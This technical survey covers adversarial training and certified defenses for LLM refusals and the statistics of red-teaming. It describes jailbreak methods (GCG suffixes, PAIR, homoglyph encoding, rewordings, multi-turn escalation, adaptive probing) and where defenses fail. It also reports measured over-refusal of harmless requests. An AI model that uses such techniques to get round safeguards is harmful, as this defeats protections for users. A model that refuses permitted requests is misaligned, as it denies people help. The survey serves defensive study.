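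Developers choose such weights by experiment. For CAT, which attacks a prompt's embeddings, Xhonneux and colleagues weighted the helpfulness term at 1 and each of the two safety terms at 0.5, and trained on seven harmless examples for every harmful one. In preliminary experiments, the term that makes harmful answers less likely tended to dominate, and some models stopped answering harmless requests. CAPO instead keeps the model close to the original, and DAT, which trains on generated prompts, penalizes changes to the model's answers in ordinary conversations.

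### A limit from testing theory

No choice of weight can make both error rates small if harmful and harmless prompts look too similar. Let P₁(x) be the probability of prompt x among harmful requests, P₀(x) its probability among harmless ones, and r(x) the probability that the model refuses it. The model answers a share 1 − Σ P₁(x)r(x) of harmful requests and refuses a share Σ P₀(x)r(x) of harmless ones. These add up to

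1 − Σ [P₁(x) − P₀(x)] r(x).

The total is smallest if the model refuses exactly those prompts that are more common among harmful requests. The sum over x then equals the total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt, so for every model

harmful requests answered + harmless requests refused ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connects this bound to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about deciding which of two distributions produced some data. The larger of the two error rates is therefore at least half of the right-hand side, the form used in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023).

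Suppose the distance is 0.9. This could happen, for instance, if nine tenths of harmful prompts had wordings that harmless users never choose, nine tenths of harmless prompts had wordings that attackers never choose, and the remaining tenth of each group followed the same distribution. The two error rates then add up to at least 10%. If a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, and its developer wants the model to answer at most 10 of the harmful ones (1%), the model has to refuse at least 9% of the harmless requests, or 90,000.

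If attackers rewrite half of the recognizable harmful prompts to match ordinary harmless ones, only 45% of harmful prompts remain recognizable, and the distance falls to 0.45.

| Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused, at least: before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 9% | 54% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 0% | 45% |

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the exact lower limit on any classifier's error against a general attacker. In an example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a pair is confusable if the attacker can make the harmful prompt identical to the harmless one. A model that treats identical text identically gets at least one prompt in each confusable pair wrong. If the largest number of confusable pairs that share no prompts is 30, every such model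 makes at least 30 mistakes on the 200 prompts, and some model makes exactly 30. Without an attacker, the limit reduces to the one from total variation distance. The paper lets the attacker change examples of both classes, but this example changes only harmful prompts because people with harmless questions have no reason to make them look dangerous.

### Requests with two uses

Rewriting a harmful request as a harmless one helps an attacker only if a good answer to the new request still serves the attacker's purpose. An attacker who asks for a cake recipe instead of a bomb recipe won't learn how to build a bomb. The prompts that matter for the limit are therefore dual-use requests, where people with different purposes send the same text.

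Suppose 10,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and one of them wants to poison somebody. A model that sees only the text must treat them all alike. Refusing prevents one harmful answer and denies 9,999 people useful safety advice, so it is worthwhile only if the harmful answer is at least 9,999 times as bad as one needless refusal. That seems unlikely for cleaning products but might be true for a question about making a virus more contagious. More training data or a better search for attacks wouldn't change the calculation.

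The developer can avoid the limit by using information outside the prompt, such as the user's verified profession. The limit also assumes that the model must either answer or refuse, but the model can give a partial answer, for example by naming the dangerous combinations without giving quantities.

### The classical argument for a conflict

Researchers studying image classifiers long debated whether robustness must reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple case in which it must. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

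If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An opponent who can change every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the opposite label, so the average is correct only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature barely moves, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

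No classifier does much better on both measures. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a natural −1 example with a misleading strong feature, which happens for 5% of −1 examples, or a +1 example after an attack, which happens for 95% of +1 examples. If a is the share of these inputs that a classifier labels +1, the classifier mislabels 0.05a of natural −1 examples and correctly labels 0.95a of attacked +1 examples. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Even unlimited data would not help, because the tradeoff comes from the distribution itself.

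Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, described the conflict with an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until an opponent changes them. In their example, inputs lie on a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, and an opponent can move any input into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. One that always gives the same label, like a model that refuses everything, has 50% for both, which is the best possible robust error.

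The training method TRADES adds a penalty for changing the output when an opponent changes the input. A parameter λ sets the balance between accuracy and this penalty. In the stripes example, the solution approaches the accurate classifier as λ grows and the constant classifier as λ shrinks to zero.

### The reply from separated classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes don't overlap like this. Suppose any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the opponent can move an input by less than r. The changed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is always right, with or without an attack.

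They checked this condition on four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in experiments typically change each pixel by at most 0.031, so the images are easily far enough apart to meet the condition. The example of Tsipras and colleagues fails the condition because its noise can move an input from either class to any point.

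Adversarially trained networks still lose ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 93.8% to 83.5%, while accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 43.5%. But accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images, so Yang and colleagues blamed poor generalization rather than an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. Results with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, support this explanation. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to TRADES raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

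*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable even when one exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve. The obstacle may be a shortage of data, as in the sample-complexity results. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes the tradeoff partly to finite data and proves that robust self-training, which also uses unlabeled examples, removes it in noiseless linear regression.

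### Which case do prompts resemble?

Prompts seem to include both cases. Requests for a bomb recipe and a cake recipe are far apart in meaning, so a model should be able to refuse one and answer the other. Harmful and harmless dual-use requests can have the same wording, which puts them at distance zero, so no separation condition can hold for them. Yang and colleagues set aside the few identical images with different labels that they found in their datasets. Developers can clean a dataset the same way, but they can't stop users from sending dual-use requests.

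In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about the overlap. They sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and measured the harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The two error rates in the testing bound add to 1 minus this gap, so the gap can't exceed the total variation distance. They then repeated the test with homoglyphs (letters replaced by lookalikes) inside a template that asked the model to work with the encoded text.

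| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Gap | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

Apart from sampling error, the gap of 0.82 means that the distance between these two kinds of plain prompt is at least that large. Most of the requests can therefore be told apart by their text, even though the topics match. But every prompt in the collection has a single label, so the test can't show how often real users send the same text for different purposes.

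Replacing letters with lookalikes is practically reversible, so it leaves the total variation distance almost unchanged. Llama's gap of zero is therefore a weakness of the model, not an unavoidable result of making it safe, and Qwen kept most of its gap on the same prompts. Yet a test that counted only harmful answers would rank Llama as the safest of the four. On two of the models, most of the loss came from the template rather than the letters. The result also varies with the disguise. Mathematical bold letters left Llama with a gap of 0.18 and Qwen with 0.77.

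### What tests of helpfulness count

Many studies measure helpfulness with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The usual procedure leaves out the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, so a model that refuses most requests in a conversation can still score well. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore also asked the MMLU questions in chat format and counted refusals. They also wrote 40 plainly harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story," in the same commanding style as the harmful training prompts, and checked by hand how many the models answered.

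| Model | MMLU score, usual procedure | MMLU questions refused in chat format, out of 5,700 | Simple requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 60.3% | 0 | 100% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 61.7% | 308 | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3% | 0 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B with CAT | 50.7% | 20 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 69.4% | 0 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 67.3% | 20 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 2 | 90% |

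R2D2, which trains on text attacks, scored slightly higher on MMLU than the ordinary Zephyr model but refused more than half of the simple requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also complied with a harmful request that used the same polite phrase. The model had apparently learned to rely on the style of a request, which made it both less helpful and less safe. Style played a role here much like that of the weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

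XSTest is a harder test of over-refusal that measures how often models refuse clearly safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Hu and colleagues reported the compliance rate, so higher is better.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 44.4% | – |
| MixAT | 45.6% | 38.8% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 53.6% | – |
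| DAT | 46.4% | 46.4% |

Every method in the table lowered compliance, typically by about 20 percentage points or more. MMLU scores barely reflected this drop, with Llama scoring 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after it. Hu and colleagues also tested a model trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. It complied 67.2% of the time, but its training data included XSTest, so the score doesn't show that it would answer new prompts of this kind.

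A method can look much more helpful on the easy tests than on the hard ones. In Zhang and colleagues' WARDEN experiments, a published MixAT version of Llama 3 answered 90% of the 40 simple requests, while the MixAT version that Hu and colleagues tested complied with fewer than half of the XSTest prompts.

### Improving safety and helpfulness together

WARDEN, which gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss, has made some models much less helpful and others apparently more helpful. The table shows the share of the 40 simple requests that each model answered.

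| Model | Base method | Without WARDEN | With learned λ | With recalculated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 90% | 100% | – |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 100% | 95% | 95% |

The Llama 3 model that answered only 65% of the requests was also the one on which no attack succeeded. Its MMLU score was 63.6%, compared with 64.2% for the CAT model without WARDEN, so the knowledge test again reflected little of the loss in helpfulness.

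Adding WARDEN to MixAT slightly lowered attack success on both Llama 3 and Zephyr and raised the share of simple requests answered to 100%. These are small differences on small tests, and the ten-point gain on Llama 3 is only four requests out of 40. The baseline was also an adversarially trained model, whereas the original versions of Llama 3 and Zephyr already answered all 40.

DAT brings larger gains, mostly in robustness. On Llama 3, it had the same XSTest compliance as CAT, and at least one attack worked on fewer than half as many requests. On Qwen, it beat MixAT on both measures. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16 made the model safer without reducing compliance, which stayed at around 40%.

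Hu and colleagues traced the trade-off by varying the weight of DAT's helpfulness penalty and the number of attack steps. When compliance was close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust as earlier methods to attacks with generated prompts. But those attacks had succeeded against the earlier methods on most requests, so keeping the model helpful meant losing most of the protection against them.

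Ordinary training can also improve a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* follows one model through a published sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 on encoded prompts. On encoded prompts, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the rate for harmless requests must have fallen from about 79% to 48%. The sum of the two error rates, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, therefore fell, which a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness would not allow. But the harm gap was still 0.34 smaller on encoded prompts than on plain text, compared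 with 0.35 before.

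## What can be certified about the refusals of a finished model?

A low loss in adversarial training shows only that the search during training found no very damaging prompt. A certificate is a proved bound on how a particular finished system behaves under a stated class of input changes. It covers every attack in that class, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and it holds however the developer trained the system.

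Such bounds are hard to prove for large networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted that no method for checking every permitted change exactly had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. They instead built a new system around the network and proved a bound for that system.

### Noise and a majority vote

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and has the network label them all. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Suppose there are only two labels, and the network gives the winning one to a noisy copy with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same if the attacker's change to the image has a Euclidean length below

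R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard Gaussian that has a share p of the distribution below it. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 if p is 90%, and 1.16 if p is 99%.

An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. The least favorable network with a given p switches labels at a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It gives the original label to the shifted copies with probability

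Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

With p = 90% and σ = 0.5, this is 61% for a change of length 0.5, still a majority, but only 38% for a change of length 0.8.

The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. The developer can't calculate p exactly and instead estimates it from many noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. The larger radius required more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

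This kind of certificate shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, since an image that the model misclassifies can also have a large certified radius.

### Voting on altered prompts

Text is discrete, so the noise for a prompt has to consist of randomly replaced or hidden characters or tokens. The distance is usually the number of characters or tokens that the attacker changes.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied smoothing to chatbots. Their method makes N copies of a prompt, randomly alters q% of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge decides whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns a random answer from the winning side. If each copy independently gets a safe answer with probability α, the chance that at least half of them do is

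Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The table gives the result for 11 copies.

| Chance that one copy gets a safe answer | Chance that most of the 11 do |
|---|---|
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 98.8% |
| 90% | 99.97% |

Voting helps if most copies get safe answers but hurts if most get harmful ones, so a guarantee needs a lower bound on α. To get this bound, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is k-unstable, meaning that an adversarial suffix stops working when at least k of its characters are changed.

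In the experiments on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters. If it takes at least 8 changes in the suffix to stop the attack (k = 8), the attack will fail on about 78% of the copies, and a vote of 11 copies will succeed 98% of the time. Altering 5% changes only 8 characters, all of which would have to fall in the suffix. That would happen in fewer than 1% of copies, so the vote would almost always fail.

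The calculation is correct, but k depends on the attack, and the developer can't know its value for an attack that doesn't exist yet. An attacker could search for a suffix that still works after more changes, or hide the request in a story that keeps its meaning despite a few typos. The certificate gives no information about α in either case.

The experiments reflect this difference. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, which searches for suffixes, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. Every extra copy requires another run of the model, and the alterations also affect harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

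### An assumption fitted to data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. They found that success rates fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, the success rate after i random replacements was roughly

0.292 e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013.

By this formula, some 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed. The researchers therefore replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, under which a copy with at least k changes in the suffix still gets a harmful answer with probability at most ε. It follows that

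α ≥ (1 − ε) × the probability that at least k changes fall in the suffix.

In the paper's example, 24 characters change in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix. The fitted curve gives k = 6 for ε = 5%. The bound on α is then about 93%, and with 10 copies the voting formula gives a chance of successful defense above 99.9%.

However, the 5% is an average over many attacks, while the voting formula requires a limit for each attack. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives every alteration and the other nineteen never survive six or more. The average is still 5%, but the vote always fails against the one durable suffix. The defense therefore succeeds only about 95% of the time, and adding copies won't help.

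Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that developers would have to refit the curve for each model and type of attack. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off higher. The analysis also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the altered copies.

### Repairing the altered copies

Random typos can confuse a model even when the request is harmless. *SmoothLLM* suggested paraphrasing as an alternative, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced the typos with transformations that preserve a prompt's meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combined the two approaches. They damage each copy of the prompt by changing characters or words, then repair it, for example by correcting the spelling, translating or summarizing. If most copies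 lead the model to comply, it answers the original prompt, so a user with a harmless request doesn't get an answer to a garbled one.

Their theorem states that most of N copies will lead to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(log(1/ε) / (2N)),

where α is now the chance that a single copy leads to a refusal. For 11 copies and ε = 5%, the condition is that α is at least 87%. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact voting formula requires only about 73%. For ε = 0.1%, the theorem would require an α above 100%, so it can't guarantee that level of safety with 11 copies.

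The theorem does not provide a certified radius, because it takes α as given and does not limit how far an attacker can lower it. Lin and colleagues add the assumption that α rises at least in proportion to the damage, at a rate L. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term refers to a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum rate of increase. An attack that survives the damage and repair would violate the assumption.

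### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an older method, erase-and-check, whose certificate doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. The method runs a safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on the full prompt and then on the prompt without its last token, its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version as harmful.

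If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request, so it catches the attack whenever the filter would catch the original request. The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without a suffix, which a developer can measure without running any attacks. This rate was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

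The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of 50 tokens and d = 20, there are 20 shortened versions to check if all the additions are at the end, 810 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and about 10^14 if they can be scattered. With DistilBERT, checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Each additional version can also cause a false alarm, although with d = 20 and additions only at the end, the method still labeled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly.

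Lin and colleagues compared these defenses on Vicuna-7B. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column shows how often the model followed harmless instructions correctly.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
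| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing preserved helpfulness best, but more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks still succeeded, as did 22% of PAIR's attacks when PAIR could adapt to the defense. It took 7.7 seconds per prompt with 10 copies, compared with 0.7 seconds with a single copy.

### Hiding tokens at random

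Sampling shortened prompts at random avoids the need to check 10^14 of them. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune the model to recognize harmful requests when some of the user's tokens are hidden. They then hide a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt and decide whether to refuse by a vote over the model's responses.

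Suppose the message has n tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes r. The probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

Votes from these copies can't change, because the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other votes. If a share p of the copies led to a refusal before the attack, refusal is certain to keep its majority only if

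p − (1 − ρ) > 1/2.

The proof by Cheng and colleagues derives this condition, but their theorem states one that is much easier to satisfy, equivalent to p > 1 − ρ, and it is wrong. If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. If the model complied whenever it saw that token, the vote would come out for compliance, even if the model had refused every copy before the attack.

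The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the correct condition could allow, even if every copy of the original prompt led to a refusal.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius, in tokens | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

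Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, where the proof certifies nothing. The method may still be a good practical defense, since they report it reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% at that setting. Their calculations used 100,000 copies per certificate and about 450 GPU-hours in total.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller radii for smoothed safety detectors, which label a prompt rather than answer it. Random alteration produces a given text with one probability from the original prompt and another from the attacker's version. The worst possible detector flags the texts that are likely under the original but unlikely under the attacker's version, until their total probability under the original reaches the measured rate p. Finding this detector is a fractional knapsack problem, like filling a bag with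 the goods worth most per kilogram, and a simple algorithm solves it exactly. The same reasoning leads to the formula for Gaussian noise.

The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o. For a detector based on Llama 3 8B, it was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could substitute tokens only within a padded region, as in a suffix attack. These certificates need no assumption about how the attack works, but they cover fewer tokens than GCG's suffixes, which are often 20 tokens long.

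### What the certified sets leave out

The number of changed words is a poor measure of meaning in certification, as it is in adversarial training. If a system refuses "How do I make a Molotov cocktail?" with a certified radius of one word, it provably also refuses "How do I make a shrimp cocktail?" A larger radius around a harmful request therefore guarantees more refusals of harmless ones.

But most rewordings of the request lie outside the radius. A radius of two words would cover the past-tense version, "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?", but not "Write a guide to making a Molotov cocktail" or a translation. Erase-and-check likewise covers text added to a request that the filter flags, but not a new wording that the filter does not flag.

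To certify a radius against such attacks using random paraphrasing as the noise, the developer would have to know how much the random paraphrases of two differently worded requests overlap. The overlap has a simple formula when the noise hides tokens, but not when a language model writes paraphrases.

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. If every turn stays safe with probability at least p, a conversation of T turns stays safe with probability at least p^T, which is only about 60% for p = 95% and ten turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing p in this bound with β, the smallest probability that a turn both stays safe and keeps a given share of its safety margin, and states that this improves the bound when β is larger than p. But any turn that meets both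 conditions is safe, so β can't be larger than p.

They also group similar conversations and bound each group separately. For GPT-4o, they report that a conversation stays safe with probability at least 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. They estimated the inputs to these bounds from 100 samples per group, which may not include the worst case. The formal result covers only small character edits, five per message in the main experiments. It does not cover Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. However, GPT-4o's measured safety against a similar attack was above the reported bounds.

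Many of these guarantees depend on the judge or filter used to classify text as harmful. When Liu and colleagues replaced a keyword-based judge with a neural classifier, Llama 2's measured safety over five turns rose from 66% to 70%, while the reported bound fell from 36% to 33%. Robey and colleagues found that when prompts were heavily altered, a model often replied that the question was meaningless, and that several judges count such replies as jailbreaks.

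The opposite mistake, labeling a harmful answer safe, is more dangerous. Suppose 60% of the altered copies of a prompt get harmful answers, and the judge recognizes only three quarters of them. It will label 55% of the answers safe, including 15% that are harmful. With 11 copies, it will label a majority of the answers safe about 63% of the time. When that happens, SmoothLLM returns a random answer from that majority, which has about a 27% chance of being harmful.

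## What does red-teaming prove when it finds few failures?

Certificates for language models cover only small edits to a prompt, so developers mostly judge refusals by red-teaming. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 randomly sampled harmful requests and it refuses them all. This result can support the conclusion that the model rarely fails on requests like the ones in the test. Without further assumptions about the model, though, no practical number of tests can support the stronger conclusion that no prompt at all would make it fail.

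Two models can behave identically except that the second gives a harmful answer to one prompt the testers did not send. Both have the same test record, but the second model's worst-case failure rate is 100%. Someone can create the same problem deliberately by planting a hidden trigger in a model.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each test is an independent random draw, and the model fails on each with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. If a value of p makes this chance smaller than 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so we can reject that value. The largest value we cannot reject satisfies

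(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a developer calculated a 95% upper limit on the failure rate for many models, the limit would fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
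|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7% | 72,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row applies to the WARDEN experiments, which used 40 harmful requests. An attack that succeeded on none of them could still work on 7% of similar requests. Trying four attacks on the same 40 requests does not amount to 160 independent tests, because a model that recognizes a request under one attack will often recognize it under another.

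When testers do find failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One failure in 10,000 tests therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.047%.

The limit on the failure rate depends on how the prompts were sampled. If the 10,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 100 requests, and all the rewordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3%. If the judge misses a third of harmful answers, the limit rises by half. The limit also applies only to the distribution of prompts that the testers sampled from, which may have little in common with what attackers send.

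### Repeated attempts

At a failure rate of 0.1%, an opponent who makes 1,000 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping that probability below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 tests without a failure to establish. In general, n tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate at which n similar tries would succeed at least once with 95% probability. Users of a popular model can easily make more tries than its testers did.

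The result also depends on what counts as a new try. One model might give a harmful answer to every harmful prompt with probability 0.1%. Another might always fail on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Someone who sends the same randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success against the first model and a 0.1% chance against the second. With 1,000 different random prompts, the chance is 63% against either. If the model fails on prompt i with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure over n prompts is

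1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Testers can't tell these two models apart from a single answer per prompt. Collecting many answers per prompt makes this possible and also helps them estimate how often rarer failures will occur.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, even when the model nearly always refuses. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts.

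This requires an assumption about the tail, meaning the few most dangerous prompts. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

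log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S equal to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a. Each tenfold increase in n therefore raises the score by the same amount, which means that −log p shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous 1% each have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the single most dangerous prompt has a failure probability of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the forecasts are as follows.

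| Most dangerous prompt in | Failure probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 5% | Forecast |

One answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures at all.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among as many as 90,000 prompts. For most of the experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than collecting and judging full answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72%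 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any prompt would fail more than half the time.

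The forecasts use only ten scores, which vary from one test set to another, and a small test set may not reach far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. A line fitted to ordinary prompts also gives no information about a separate group of prompts on which the model behaves differently. The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, though Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

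### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. Each try then depends on the earlier answers, so the formulas for independent tests no longer apply.

Suppose an attack works only if the attacker makes three correct choices, each from ten options. A random combination works one time in 1,000, and 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of finding nothing. But if the attacker can tell from the model's answers when a single choice is correct, they can work out each choice separately and will succeed within 30 tries.

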